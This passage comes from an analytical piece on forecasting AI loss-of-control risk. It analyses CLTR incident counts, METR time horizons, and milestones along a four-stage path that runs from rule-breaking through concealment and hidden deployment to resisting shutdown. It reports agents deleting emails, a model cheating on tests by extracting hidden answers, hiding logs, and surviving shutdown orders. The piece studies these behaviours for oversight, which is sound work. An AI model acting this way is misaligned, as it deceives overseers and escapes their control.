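The fit also gives a reason to doubt that growth was exponential. The best-fitting exponential curve predicts about 49, 352 and 297 incidents in the three blocks. The actual counts were higher in the first and third blocks and lower in the second, and chance would produce a mismatch this large less than one time in a thousand. Growth was slow at first and fast later, so the doubling time was not constant even within the five months used for the estimate.

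### How precise the estimate is

If incidents happen independently of one another at a steady rate, the number in a month follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. A month in which one expects 65 incidents will then usually bring somewhere between 49 and 81. For the logarithm of a count N the standard error is about 1/√N, and for the logarithm of a ratio of two counts it is

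√(1/N₁ + 1/N₂) = √(1/65 + 1/319) = 0.136.

The 95% interval for ln(N₂/N₁) is 1.591 plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 1.32 to 1.86. The doubling time is therefore between 45 and 63 days. More than four-fifths of the variance comes from the first count, N₁ = 65, so a more thorough search in the final month would hardly have narrowed the interval.

Incidents of this kind are not independent, though. When a developer releases a model with a fault, many users run into it in the same week, and one widely shared post prompts other people to publish their own stories. So the counts vary more than a Poisson distribution predicts. Statisticians describe this with a dispersion factor φ, the ratio of the actual variance to the mean, and multiply the standard error by √φ.

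CLTR doesn't publish φ, but one of its significance tests contains enough information to estimate it. The test compares the average daily counts in the first and last months, 2.0 and 10.0, and gives a t-statistic of 10.29. Working backwards, the daily variances in the two months must add up to about 19. Poisson variances would add up to 12, so φ is about 1.6 and the interval widens to between 43 and 66 days. (Part of the excess is simply growth within each month.)

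That figure still depends on the assumption that each day is independent of the next. If the effect of a release lasts two weeks, φ for a whole month is larger. With φ = 4, chosen for illustration, the interval runs from 39 to 79 days.

Merging duplicate posts removes the worst of the clustering. Without it, the email-deletion story, which had 112 posts, could have added 111 to a single month's count. If all of them had fallen in the last month, that month's count would have been 430 instead of 319, and the doubling time would have dropped to 44 days.

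None of this casts doubt on the increase itself. When each day from the first month is paired with each day from the last, the later day has more incidents in about 1,017 of the 1,024 pairs, counting ties as half. But a significance test based on these pairs only rules out chance as the explanation. It can't distinguish a change in the AI systems from something that merely made people post more.

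### Dividing by exposure

If the count is a rate multiplied by exposure, and both grow exponentially, their growth rates add. In terms of doubling times,

1/T(rate) = 1/T(count) − 1/T(exposure).

CLTR had no measure of how much people used AI agents, so it compared the incidents with two kinds of post on X. The first kind was pre-screened posts, which a filtering model had selected as possible reports of misbehaviour. The second kind mentioned AI along with a negative reaction, such as an angry emoji.

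| Denominator | First month | Last month | Rise in incidents per post | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 4.9 times (count only) | 52 days |
| Pre-screened posts | 31,159 | 53,449 | 2.94 times | 77 days |
| Negative posts about AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 3.51 times | 66 days |

The table shows the increases as CLTR reported them. Dividing the monthly totals gives 2.86 and 3.87 instead, probably because CLTR averaged the daily ratios. The second difference is larger and changes the doubling time from 66 days to 61.

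Dividing the incident count by the number of pre-screened posts corrects for a growing habit of sharing stories about misbehaving AI, but it may correct too much. If agents delete more files, more users will complain about deleted files, so the number of pre-screened posts will rise too. The division then removes some of the real growth in incidents, and the true doubling time is shorter than 77 days.

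This objection applies less to negative posts about AI, because people also complain about AI for reasons unrelated to disobedient agents. That also makes them a weaker guide to how many users would post a screenshot of an agent's log. The two corrected figures are best read as imperfect guesses at the same quantity, and its true value may lie outside the range between them.

Neither denominator accounts for the growth in agent use, which is the most important form of exposure here. Between November and March, companies released several models built for long tasks, and the open-source agent framework OpenClaw came out. Someone who asked a chatbot questions in October might have had an agent editing files all day by March. That person could experience many more incidents without becoming more inclined to complain about AI.

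If agent use doubled every 60 days, a figure made up for illustration, it quadrupled over the 120 days between the two midpoints. Incidents per unit of use then rose only 1.23-fold, for a doubling time of about 400 days. If use grew 4.9-fold, as the incident count did, the rate did not change. If use grew faster than that, the rate fell even though the count rose.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that wider deployment, heavier use or changes in reporting could explain the increase. They note that measuring a model's propensity to scheme would require knowing how many times it could have schemed but did not. Developers are in a much better position to supply that number. Anthropic could report six affected runs out of 141,006 because it had also recorded the unaffected runs.

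### The trend after March

The middle of July 2026 is about 141 days after the middle of CLTR's last month. If the series keeps doubling every 52 days, it reaches about 2,000 incidents in July. With a doubling time of 66 days it reaches about 1,400, and with 77 days about 1,100. The last two forecasts assume that the number of posts stays at its March level, so any further growth in posting would raise them.

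IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report on CLTR's later figures, puts the July count at 306.

All three projections were far too high, even allowing for their error bars. The slowest growth in the widest interval above, a doubling time of 79 days, implies more than 1,000 incidents. A forecast of no growth, or 309 incidents, would have been the most accurate. That was partly luck, because the same forecast would have been badly wrong for June, a month earlier. No growth predicts about 300 incidents for June and a 52-day doubling time predicts about 1,300, but IT之家 gives 158.

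July's 306 incidents were fewer than the 319 that CLTR had found over a slightly longer period in February and March. July's daily average was also slightly lower, at 9.9 compared with 10.0. Nevertheless, The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) and the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* both reported a record in their headlines.

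According to IT之家, the observatory logged a record 338 incidents in the 30 days to 7 August, the latest figure available. That is 11.3 a day, compared with an earlier peak of 10.5 a day in March. The total is 32 higher than July's. Since the 30 days leave out the first eight days of July and add the first seven of August, the count was still rising when July ended.

A change in the counting rule could also make July and March hard to compare, though two facts are mildly reassuring. The definition of an incident quoted in Eastern Eye (clear evidence suggesting scheming or related behaviour) matches the one in CLTR's paper. The March peak of 10.5 a day is also close to the paper's average of 10.0 for its last month, so the observatory does not seem to have rescored its old data on a very different scale. But it may still have changed its search terms or scoring model, and because so many incidents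 are right at the cut-off, a small change in either could change the total a lot.

The spring count has to be estimated from IT之家's running total of 1,664 on 9 August. If this total starts in October 2025, subtracting the paper's 698, the June and July counts and roughly 100 for early August leaves about 400 incidents for the 80 days from 13 March to the end of May, or five a day. If it covers only 2026, as in the headline, the spring figure is between six and ten a day. Either way, growth had stopped, and by June the daily rate was about half its early March level.

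The same series therefore supports almost any doubling time, depending on where one starts and stops.

| Period compared | Incidents per day | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| October–November to February–March | 2.0 to 10.0 | 52 days |
| October–November to July | 2.0 to 9.9 | 115 days |
| February–March to July | 10.0 to 9.9 | No growth |
| June to July | 5.3 to 9.9 | 34 days |

The June-to-July estimate has a Poisson interval of roughly 26 to 48 days, but it deserves as little confidence as the 52-day estimate, which looked similarly precise in March. The interval accounts for chance variation in the counts but assumes that growth is exponential and will continue, and growth has since stopped.

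Incident counts may have fallen in spring because AI developers fixed some of the faults behind the incidents reported in winter, or because agent use levelled off for a time. Users may also have stopped finding it remarkable that an agent ignored an instruction. In that case, a smaller share of incidents reached X, and the counts stopped tracking the behaviour. Eastern Eye reports that software developers using AI at work posted most of this year's cases, so a change of habit in that one profession could change the overall trend. The counts alone can't separate these explanations, and a forecaster who can't explain the fall has no good basis for extrapolating the rise that followed it.

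### Forecasting the AI Incident Database

Annual totals fluctuate less than monthly ones. A hackathon team used them to build a forecasting model for the AI Incident Database, which covers every kind of harm from AI, including fraud and misinformation. Its core is a Poisson regression on the yearly number of incidents. The regression gives recent years more weight and allows the growth rate to change in 2021, when the recorded total began to climb steeply. A second model divides the total among seven categories of risk, and the team used random simulations to compute the uncertainty intervals.

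The median forecast rises from 302 incidents in 2025 to 438 in 2026 and 1,902 in 2030. This is about 45% growth a year, or a doubling time of 23 months, more than ten times the 52 days calculated from CLTR's first five months of data. The two doubling times don't conflict, because they describe different populations of incidents. The forecast category closest to the four-stage path, failures and limitations of AI systems, accounts for only 59 of the 438 incidents forecast for 2026.

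The team tested the model by training it on the data up to a given year and forecasting the next one. They compared it with a naive rule that scales up the average of the last three years by recent growth. The errors, in incidents, were as follows (the naive error for 2022 is derived from the published average).

| Year | Actual total | Error of the model | Error of the naive rule |
|---|---|---|---|
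| 2022 | 98 | 7 | about 3 |
| 2023 | 149 | 29 | 21 |
| 2024 | 215 | 11 | 55 |
| Average | | 15.7 | 26.4 |

The model's forecasts were off by 10.6% on average, compared with 14.3% for the naive rule. The model's lower average error comes entirely from 2024, when the total jumped; the naive rule was closer in the other two years. The team argues that accuracy matters most when incidents surge. That may be right, but one surge is weak evidence that the model will predict the next one. The model forecast too few incidents in all three years.

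The team then adjusted the width of its 90% intervals until they contained the actual totals for all three years. Slightly narrower intervals missed 2023. The team calls the result well calibrated, but three years of data cannot establish that. Intervals that contain only 70% of outcomes would still contain three in a row about a third of the time, and the team chose the width using the same years on which it reports the coverage. The intervals are also very wide, averaging about 1.7 times the total, so an interval around a total of 200 would span about 340 incidents.

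The interval for 2030 is odder because it implies more certainty than a forecast for next year, when a forecast five years ahead should be less certain. It runs from about 1,250 to 2,500, a width of only two-thirds of the median. The headline claim that incidents will increase 6 to 11 times by 2030 also depends on using the 2024 total, 215, as the baseline. Measured from the model's own median for 2025, the increase is 4 to 8 times.

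Atherton (2026) reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that the database added 148 incident numbers from May to July. The median forecast of 438 for 2026 works out to about 110 per quarter, so the database grew roughly a third faster than forecast in those months. The comparison is loose because editors add incidents after they happen, and some of the 148 may date from earlier periods. The team also notes that a single person compiled half of the reports in the database, so the count might fall if that person worked less, even if AI had not become safer.

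Another limitation of the model is that its design pushes the forecast path upwards and prevents dips that the team considers implausible. In CLTR's series, the count fell by about half between March and June, then nearly doubled. A model that treats dips as implausible would have had trouble with both changes.

### From a rising count to the later stages

If a fixed share of the events that complete stage 1 go on to complete the whole path, expected completions grow at the same rate as stage 1 events. If that share were one in 10,000, 300 stage 1 events a month would produce a completion about every 33 months, and 2,000 a month would produce one every five months. The failed forecast for July therefore matters greatly under this assumption.

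Whether a rising incident count means that later stages are closer depends on why it is rising. If people only report more, the number of real events stays the same and the later stages are no closer. If people use agents more, real events increase and so does the chance that one of them reaches a later stage, even though the risk per hour of use is unchanged. If agents become more inclined to overstep, the risk per hour rises as well, and the same inclination may make concealment more likely. A forecaster who sees only the total has to assign some probability to each of these explanations.

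The share of incidents that proceed to later stages may also change as the count rises. New users may bring mostly trivial incidents, such as an agent editing the wrong file, which would lower the share. However, Eastern Eye reports that the observatory classed a growing proportion of incidents as higher severity because of the degree of deception or misalignment. This trend would be more informative about stages 2 to 4 than the total, but the article gives no numbers, and better screenshots could account for part of the increase.

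Trends get harder to measure further along the path. Only 30 of CLTR's first 698 incidents were serious enough to score 7 or more. If these grew at the same rate as the rest, there were about three in the first month and 14 in the last. The doubling time calculated from those two counts has a 95% interval of roughly 30 to 280 days, even before allowing for clustering.

The strict counts for stages 3 and 4 are still zero, so they have no doubling time. More incidents of overreach don't change this, because deleting inboxes, however often, doesn't show that an agent can hide from an investigation or survive a shutdown. To estimate progress towards those stages, forecasters have to measure the abilities they require, which developers and outside testers can do before any incident occurs.

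## Projecting capability trends to a stage threshold

To project when AI agents could complete stage 3 or 4, a forecaster chooses a capability that the stage requires, sets the level that would be sufficient, fits a trend to past measurements and works out when the trend reaches that level. If the capability doubles at regular intervals,

crossing date = now + doubling time × log₂(threshold / present value).

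The logarithm is the number of doublings remaining. A capability that has to grow eightfold needs three doublings, so with a doubling time of four months it crosses the threshold in a year. Forecasters estimate the doubling time much as they do for incident counts, except that each data point is an AI model instead of a month.

Capability projections often use METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans.

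### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts by timing people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks and, for most tasks, takes the geometric mean of the times in which they succeeded. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

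P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon (the task length at which the formula gives one half), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With time on a logarithmic axis, this is an S-shaped logistic curve. An agent with a horizon of two hours and β = 1 would succeed at 67% of one-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks.

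The horizon measures how hard a task is by how long it takes a person, not how long the agent runs, and agents usually finish several times faster than people. The people METR times know little about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours. A computer can check whether the agent succeeded on these tasks, which is not true of most office work. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one.

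Suppose a forecaster judges that setting up the hidden deployment of stage 3 would take a skilled person a working month, or about 167 hours (2,000 hours a year divided by 12). Doubling this assumed figure would delay the crossing by one doubling time.

### From 16 hours to a working month

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so 16 hours is the highest defensible starting point. Going from 16 to 167 hours takes about 3.4 doublings (log₂(167/16)). In January, METR (2026) published three doubling times, each fitted to data from a different start date.

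| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Time from 16 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 665 days |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 443 days |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 300 days |

METR issued its warning on 8 May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. If the best models were at 16 hours that day, they would reach 167 hours in March 2028, July 2027 or March 2027. (In March METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, so its current values differ somewhat from those of January.)

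The choice of fitting window adds more uncertainty than the statistical error within one fit, so a forecast that reports only one fit's interval omits the larger source. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which puts the crossing between 362 and 545 days away, a range of about six months. The crossing estimates from the three windows span a full year, and the other two doubling times both fall outside that doubling-time interval.

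Choosing the window requires judgment. A long one includes years that may no longer be relevant, while a short one relies on a handful of models, so a lucky run of releases can look like a new trend. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. Five months later, METR's fit to all models since 2024 gave 109 days on its old tasks and 89 on its new ones.

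The choice of tasks also matters. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. With lower estimates at the start of the trend and higher ones at the end, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. This brings the crossing in the example forward by almost four months, even though the AI systems were the same.

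The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between one person's time and another's would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or 157 days at the middle doubling time. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would affect the doubling time.

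### The reliability a stage requires

An agent that has only one chance to stay hidden needs better odds than 50%. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to convert the 50% horizon to other success rates. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing during every minute that the task would take a person. Its success rate then falls exponentially with the length of the task, the 50% horizon is a half-life, and the horizon at success rate p is

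T_p = T₅₀ × ln p / ln 0.5.

The 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them can make the whole task fail, and that agents are bad at recovering from their mistakes.

METR's measurements have moved away from this prediction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had horizons of 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to the predicted 0.32 given the noise. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's figures for GPT-5 as 25 minutes and 2 hours 17 minutes, a ratio of 0.18. Claude Opus 4.5 had horizons of 27 minutes and 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original suite, a ratio of 0.09.

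The crossing date depends heavily on the required success rate. The table shows how many days pass before agents that start with a 50% horizon of 16 hours can complete 167-hour tasks at each success rate.

| Required success rate | 88.6-day doubling | 130.8-day doubling | 196.5-day doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 300 | 443 | 665 |
| 80%, if the ratio is 0.32 | 445 | 656 | 986 |
| 80%, if the ratio is 0.09 | 603 | 890 | 1,337 |
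| 99%, if the failure rate is constant | 841 | 1,242 | 1,865 |

These figures depend on the assumption that horizons at all success rates double equally fast. But from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon grew 4.9-fold and the 80% horizon only 1.8-fold. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, however. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that METR's 80% horizon has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, close to the middle column.

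A low ratio doesn't necessarily mean that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, although Ord has since drawn that conclusion. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a low ratio can also arise when the failure rate is constant within every task, if some tasks are harder per minute than others. Nearly all the successes on long tasks then come from the easier ones, so average success falls more slowly than any single exponential would, producing the same flat curve. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the original essay.

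Repeated runs of the same task provide the missing information. With a constant failure rate, a model is as likely to succeed four times in a row at one task as to succeed once at a task four times as long, so the horizon for four successes out of four should be four times shorter than the ordinary one. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which it was only about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter. So runs of the same task have the same outcome more often than they would with a constant failure rate, even if tasks differ in difficulty.

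Zhao offers two explanations. The failure rate may rise during a task, or human time may be a loose measure of a task's difficulty for an AI system. Both fit the data, and the test treats repeated runs as independent. METR's description of GPT-5 fits the second explanation. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

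How much an agent with a 50% success rate gains from retrying depends on whether its failures are random or tied to particular tasks. If each attempt independently has a 50% chance of success, the agent will almost certainly succeed at least once in ten attempts. If it always succeeds at half of the tasks and always fails at the other half, its chance of completing a randomly chosen task is still 50% after ten attempts.

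Success on tasks beyond the horizon depends even more on the shape of the curve. For an agent with a 16-hour horizon, a constant failure rate gives a 0.07% chance of completing a 167-hour task, while a curve as flat as Opus 4.5's gives about 20%. Even a 0.07% chance could matter if failed attempts go unnoticed, because a thousand independent attempts would produce at least one success about half the time. If a single failure alerts the operators, the 99% row of the table is more relevant. A forecaster therefore needs to know something about the monitoring before choosing a success rate.

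### Extrapolations that ran late

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, now a researcher at METR, published a forecast for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year. The median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. By early March, METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called the forecast much too conservative. One more doubling in the remaining ten months would reach the median.

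METR's three doubling times would also have underpredicted Opus 4.6's time horizon. Opus 4.5 measured 320 minutes on the enlarged suite, and Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later. Extrapolating over that period gives 7.0, 8.0 or 9.7 hours, depending on the doubling time, all below the measured 12 hours. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes all three predictions, so this result alone can't show which doubling time was best.

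The UK institute's cyber tests are a harsher check on trend projections. AISI measures the length of cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting a security flaw, that models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months, and leaving out any one model kept it between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends.

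The miss is clearest when projecting from an earlier model. AISI gives Claude Sonnet 4.5, which METR added to its chart in September 2025, an 80% cyber horizon of 16 minutes. Reaching eight hours from there would take 4.9 doublings, or 39 months on the November trend and 23 months on the February trend. By May 2026, about eight months after Sonnet 4.5 appeared, Mythos Preview was solving all six of AISI's tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt.

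Six tasks are too few to estimate the new horizon precisely, and AISI had timed few people on them. AISI is unsure whether the two models are part of a faster trend or a single jump. It had also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), because without a limit the models succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon. The February range of 4.1 to 5.0 months was narrow because past models' results were consistent with one another, which doesn't guarantee that the next model's results will fit the same pattern.

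In both cases, capability arrived earlier than the trend implied, whereas the extrapolation of CLTR's incident counts predicted far too many incidents for July. The two capability misses make the 196.5-day doubling time hard to defend as a central estimate for the near term, but they don't justify shifting every capability forecast earlier.

### Above 16 hours

To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the agent usually completes and longer ones that it usually fails. It is running out of the longer ones. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January suite would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of those and estimated the rest.

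When an agent solves nearly every task, the upper end of the interval becomes very uncertain. The interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, covers 3.6 doublings, while going from 16 hours to the 167-hour threshold takes 3.4. The uncertainty about where agents are now is therefore larger than the distance to the threshold, and a projection that starts at exactly 16 hours does not account for that uncertainty.

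In June, METR (2026) found that its time horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated attempts to cheat. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Scoring such a run as a success raises the estimate, and scoring it as a failure lowers it, perhaps by too much if the model could have solved the task honestly. The cheating is also evidence of progress along the four-stage path, because an agent that knowingly breaks the rules of a test has completed stage 1.

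METR published its newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the update as showing continued exponential growth for some capabilities but weaker performance on tasks that require judgment. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

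AI systems may also be shortening the doubling time by helping to build their successors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a 5 November report in which METR estimated that development at Anthropic, as measured by well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. METR attributed most of the increase to help from AI models. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

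An accelerating trend matters more when the threshold is further away. If the first doubling takes 130.8 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the 3.4 doublings to 167 hours take about 392 days instead of 443. The 6.8 doublings needed for 80% success at the lower ratio take 669 days instead of 890. METR found that an exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that accelerates towards a fixed date. That result can't rule out a change that began later.

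### Benchmark tasks and real work

A projection also depends on whether the measured capability is the one the stage requires. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reported horizons of 50 to more than 200 minutes in software and reasoning, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were growing at similar rates but were 40 to 100 times shorter. If a stage depended on that skill, the gap would delay the projected date by 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or roughly two years at 130.8 days per doubling. Self-driving improved more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year.

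Agents' concealment skills may lag behind their programming skills in the same way, since METR found the AI companies' internal agents much weaker at stealth. Agents' time horizon on software tasks could therefore pass 167 hours well before they can keep a deployment hidden for a day.

Real work is harder for agents than benchmark tasks, even within programming. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete its researchers' tasks without help. From March to October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Drawing METR's curve through the middle of each range gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. Both horizons are far below 16 hours, but the implied doubling time of five months is fairly close to METR's.

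At 80% success, by contrast, the same curves give horizons of about 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October, which is hardly any growth. These values are extrapolated well beyond the observed success rates, so they are only a rough guide, but they are consistent with Naam's argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam calculates that extrapolated METR horizons at 80% success are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's, and that the gap is widening. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or about 22 months at 130.8 days per doubling.

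Naam is right that nobody should read a benchmark horizon as the length of real project an agent can handle, but the consequences for stage 3 are less clear. Office work is hard for agents in large part because its goals are unclear and its results take judgment to assess. An agent setting up a hidden server has a definite goal and can check whether the server is running, which is closer to METR's tasks. Avoiding notice by people who may react unexpectedly is more like the messy work on which agents do worse.

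### Why a crossing date is not a completion date

The main objection to this method is that reaching a capability threshold doesn't complete a stage. An agent able to run a hidden deployment may not be inclined to, may lack access to the servers it needs, or may try and be caught by monitoring. AISI says that its results don't show when AI will reach any particular threshold or how well the capabilities will work against defended systems. Mythos Preview broke into simulated corporate networks, one of them in a 32-step attack, but those networks had no defenders.

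Defenders of the method reply that capability still limits when a stage becomes possible. If agents can't complete stage 3 below a certain capability level, the probability that they complete it by a given date can't exceed the probability that they have reached that level by then. A forecaster who thinks there is a 60% chance of crossing the threshold by July 2027 can give stage 3 any probability from zero to 60% by that date without contradiction. An upper limit alone is still useful for deciding when stronger monitoring must be in place.

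The limit is valid only if the threshold is a minimum, and the minimum depends on the defences. If monitoring is as weak as OpenAI's was during the Hugging Face attack, 167 hours could be far too high a threshold for stage 3. Agents could also complete the stage long before any single attempt has a 50% chance of success if they can make a thousand attempts unnoticed.

Defences can improve as well. If the required capability itself doubles every D days while the agents' capability doubles every T days,

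days to crossing = log₂(threshold / present value) / (1/T − 1/D).

If T is 130.8 days and defences improve half as fast as the agents, the 443 days in the example become 885. If defences improve at least as fast as the agents, agents that start below the threshold never cross it. However, a company that switches off its monitoring may lower the threshold to what its agents can already do.

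## Forecasting milestones and updating on them

A forecaster who projects that agents will be able to complete stage 3 by July 2027 can start checking the projection before then. If it is right, other things should happen before that date, and the forecaster can write these down in advance as milestones with their own dates. Each milestone met or missed is then a reason to revise the estimate.

### From stages to questions

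The milestone given earlier is too easy to satisfy. It requires only that a developer publicly confirm before 1 January 2028 that its agents ran for 24 hours after a shutdown order. A drill in which the company tells its agents to resist would count, and so would a network outage that keeps the shutdown command from arriving. Yet a real case from November 2027 wouldn't count if the company kept it quiet until February 2028.

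A stricter version would require that nobody had told the agents to resist, that something the agents did kept them running, and that the developer, a regulator or an outside investigator confirm this by 30 June 2028. The later deadline for confirmation allows for companies that disclose incidents months after the event. Such an event is so unlikely in the period that a forecaster would learn almost nothing from the question for years, so the list also needs milestones that could be reached sooner.

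| Stage | Possible milestone for the end of 2027 | Cheap way to satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | A developer reports that an agent deleted logs to hide an unauthorised action | An agent deletes logs while freeing disk space |
| 3 | An audit finds agents that ran for a week on a developer's machines without any employee knowing | An employee started the job and forgot it |
| 3 (ability only) | METR reports a 50% time horizon of at least 167 hours | A developer trains its model on very similar tasks |
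| 4 | Agents keep themselves running for 24 hours after a shutdown order | A drill or an outage |

The time horizon is the easiest of these to check, but it relates to the outcome only through capability. The audit is the closest to stage 3, but it can succeed only if somebody pays for audits.

Public warnings are rarely in this form. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, as saying there is a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or the government will be overthrown. The statement has a deadline but no numerical probability, so if neither event happens in that time, he and his critics can both claim to have been right. Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 was also too vague to grade. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restated it so that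 events could prove it true or false, and put its probability at around 6%. The post also described Anthropic's lack of intermediate predictions as unfortunate, since they would have let people start grading before the deadline.

Some questions are too important to drop even though nobody can write a clear test for resolving them. For these, Sempere (2023), in *AI safety forecasting questions*, suggested a "resolution council" that would decide by judgment. The council could exclude a drill or an outage even if nobody had foreseen it. But forecasters would then have to predict the council's decisions as well as the events themselves.

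### How much a milestone should change an estimate

Suppose a forecaster considers two hypotheses, that progress is fast and that it is slow, and gives the fast one a probability of 0.30. A certain milestone has a 0.6 chance of happening within a year if progress is fast and a 0.2 chance if it is slow. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another, here 0.6/0.2, or 3. Bayes' rule then says

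odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The odds before are 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. If the milestone happens, they become 1.29, which is a probability of 0.56.

To estimate the probability of the harmful outcome, the forecaster also needs its probability under each hypothesis. If it is 10% when progress is fast and 1% when progress is slow (both figures are invented), the overall probability rises from 3.7% to 6.1%. The probability of the outcome less than doubles, although the milestone tripled the odds of fast progress.

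Now a second milestone happens, with the same probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2. If it is separate evidence, the forecaster multiplies by 3 again, and the fast hypothesis reaches 0.79. But if the second milestone follows automatically from the first, it was certain under both hypotheses once the first had happened. Its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.56. The general rule for a second milestone M₂ after a first one M₁ is

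likelihood ratio of M₂ = P(M₂ | M₁, fast) / P(M₂ | M₁, slow).

Most pairs fall in between. If, once the first milestone has occurred, the second has a probability of 0.9 under the fast hypothesis and 0.6 under the slow one, then observing the second gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raises the probability of the fast hypothesis to 0.66.

Forecasters can easily double count evidence, because one strong model can reach several milestones in the same month. Claude Mythos Preview reached the top of METR's usable range and also solved all of the UK AI Security Institute's longest cyber tasks. Since both results came from the same model, a forecaster who had already updated on the first should have asked how surprising the second still was.

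### When the date passes

If the year ends without the milestone, the forecaster uses the probabilities of it not happening, which are 0.4 under the fast hypothesis and 0.8 under the slow one. The likelihood ratio is 0.5, and the probability of fast progress falls from 0.30 to 0.18. This change is smaller than the rise to 0.56 because the milestone had only a 32% chance of happening overall. Averaging the two possible estimates, weighted by how likely each result was, gives back the original 0.30 apart from rounding (0.32 × 0.56 + 0.68 × 0.18). If a forecaster expects the evidence to raise or lower their estimate on average, their starting estimate is wrong.

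The forecaster should also update before the last day. If, under each hypothesis, the milestone is equally likely to happen at any moment (a constant hazard rate), six months without the milestone lower the probability to 0.23.

Concealment makes the absence of public reports weaker evidence. Suppose that only half of all occurrences become public by the deadline, whichever hypothesis is true. The chance of no report is then 0.7 if progress is fast and 0.9 if it is slow, so the absence of a report lowers the probability of fast progress only to 0.25. A public report still has a likelihood ratio of 3, because its chances under the two hypotheses are 0.3 and 0.1. For stages 2 and 3, where concealment is part of the definition, a forecaster should therefore update much less on a year without reports than on a confirmed case.

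A missed milestone changed ryan_greenblatt's forecast in August 2025. He had seen fairly compelling arguments that much larger training runs could make progress very fast that year, perhaps reaching a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's measured time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, and he concluded that progress was only a little faster than the historical rate.

That was a reasonable update, but "no" was a crude summary of the evidence. GPT-5's time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes was 1.8 doublings short of eight hours. At the 135-day doubling time he reported for 2025, closing that gap would take about eight months, and Opus 4.6 passed eight hours on METR's central estimate after six months. A forecaster who recorded only that the milestone had failed would have treated a time horizon of ten minutes as the same result. Where the underlying quantity can be measured, forecasters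 should assign likelihoods to the measured value, not only to whether it reached the threshold.

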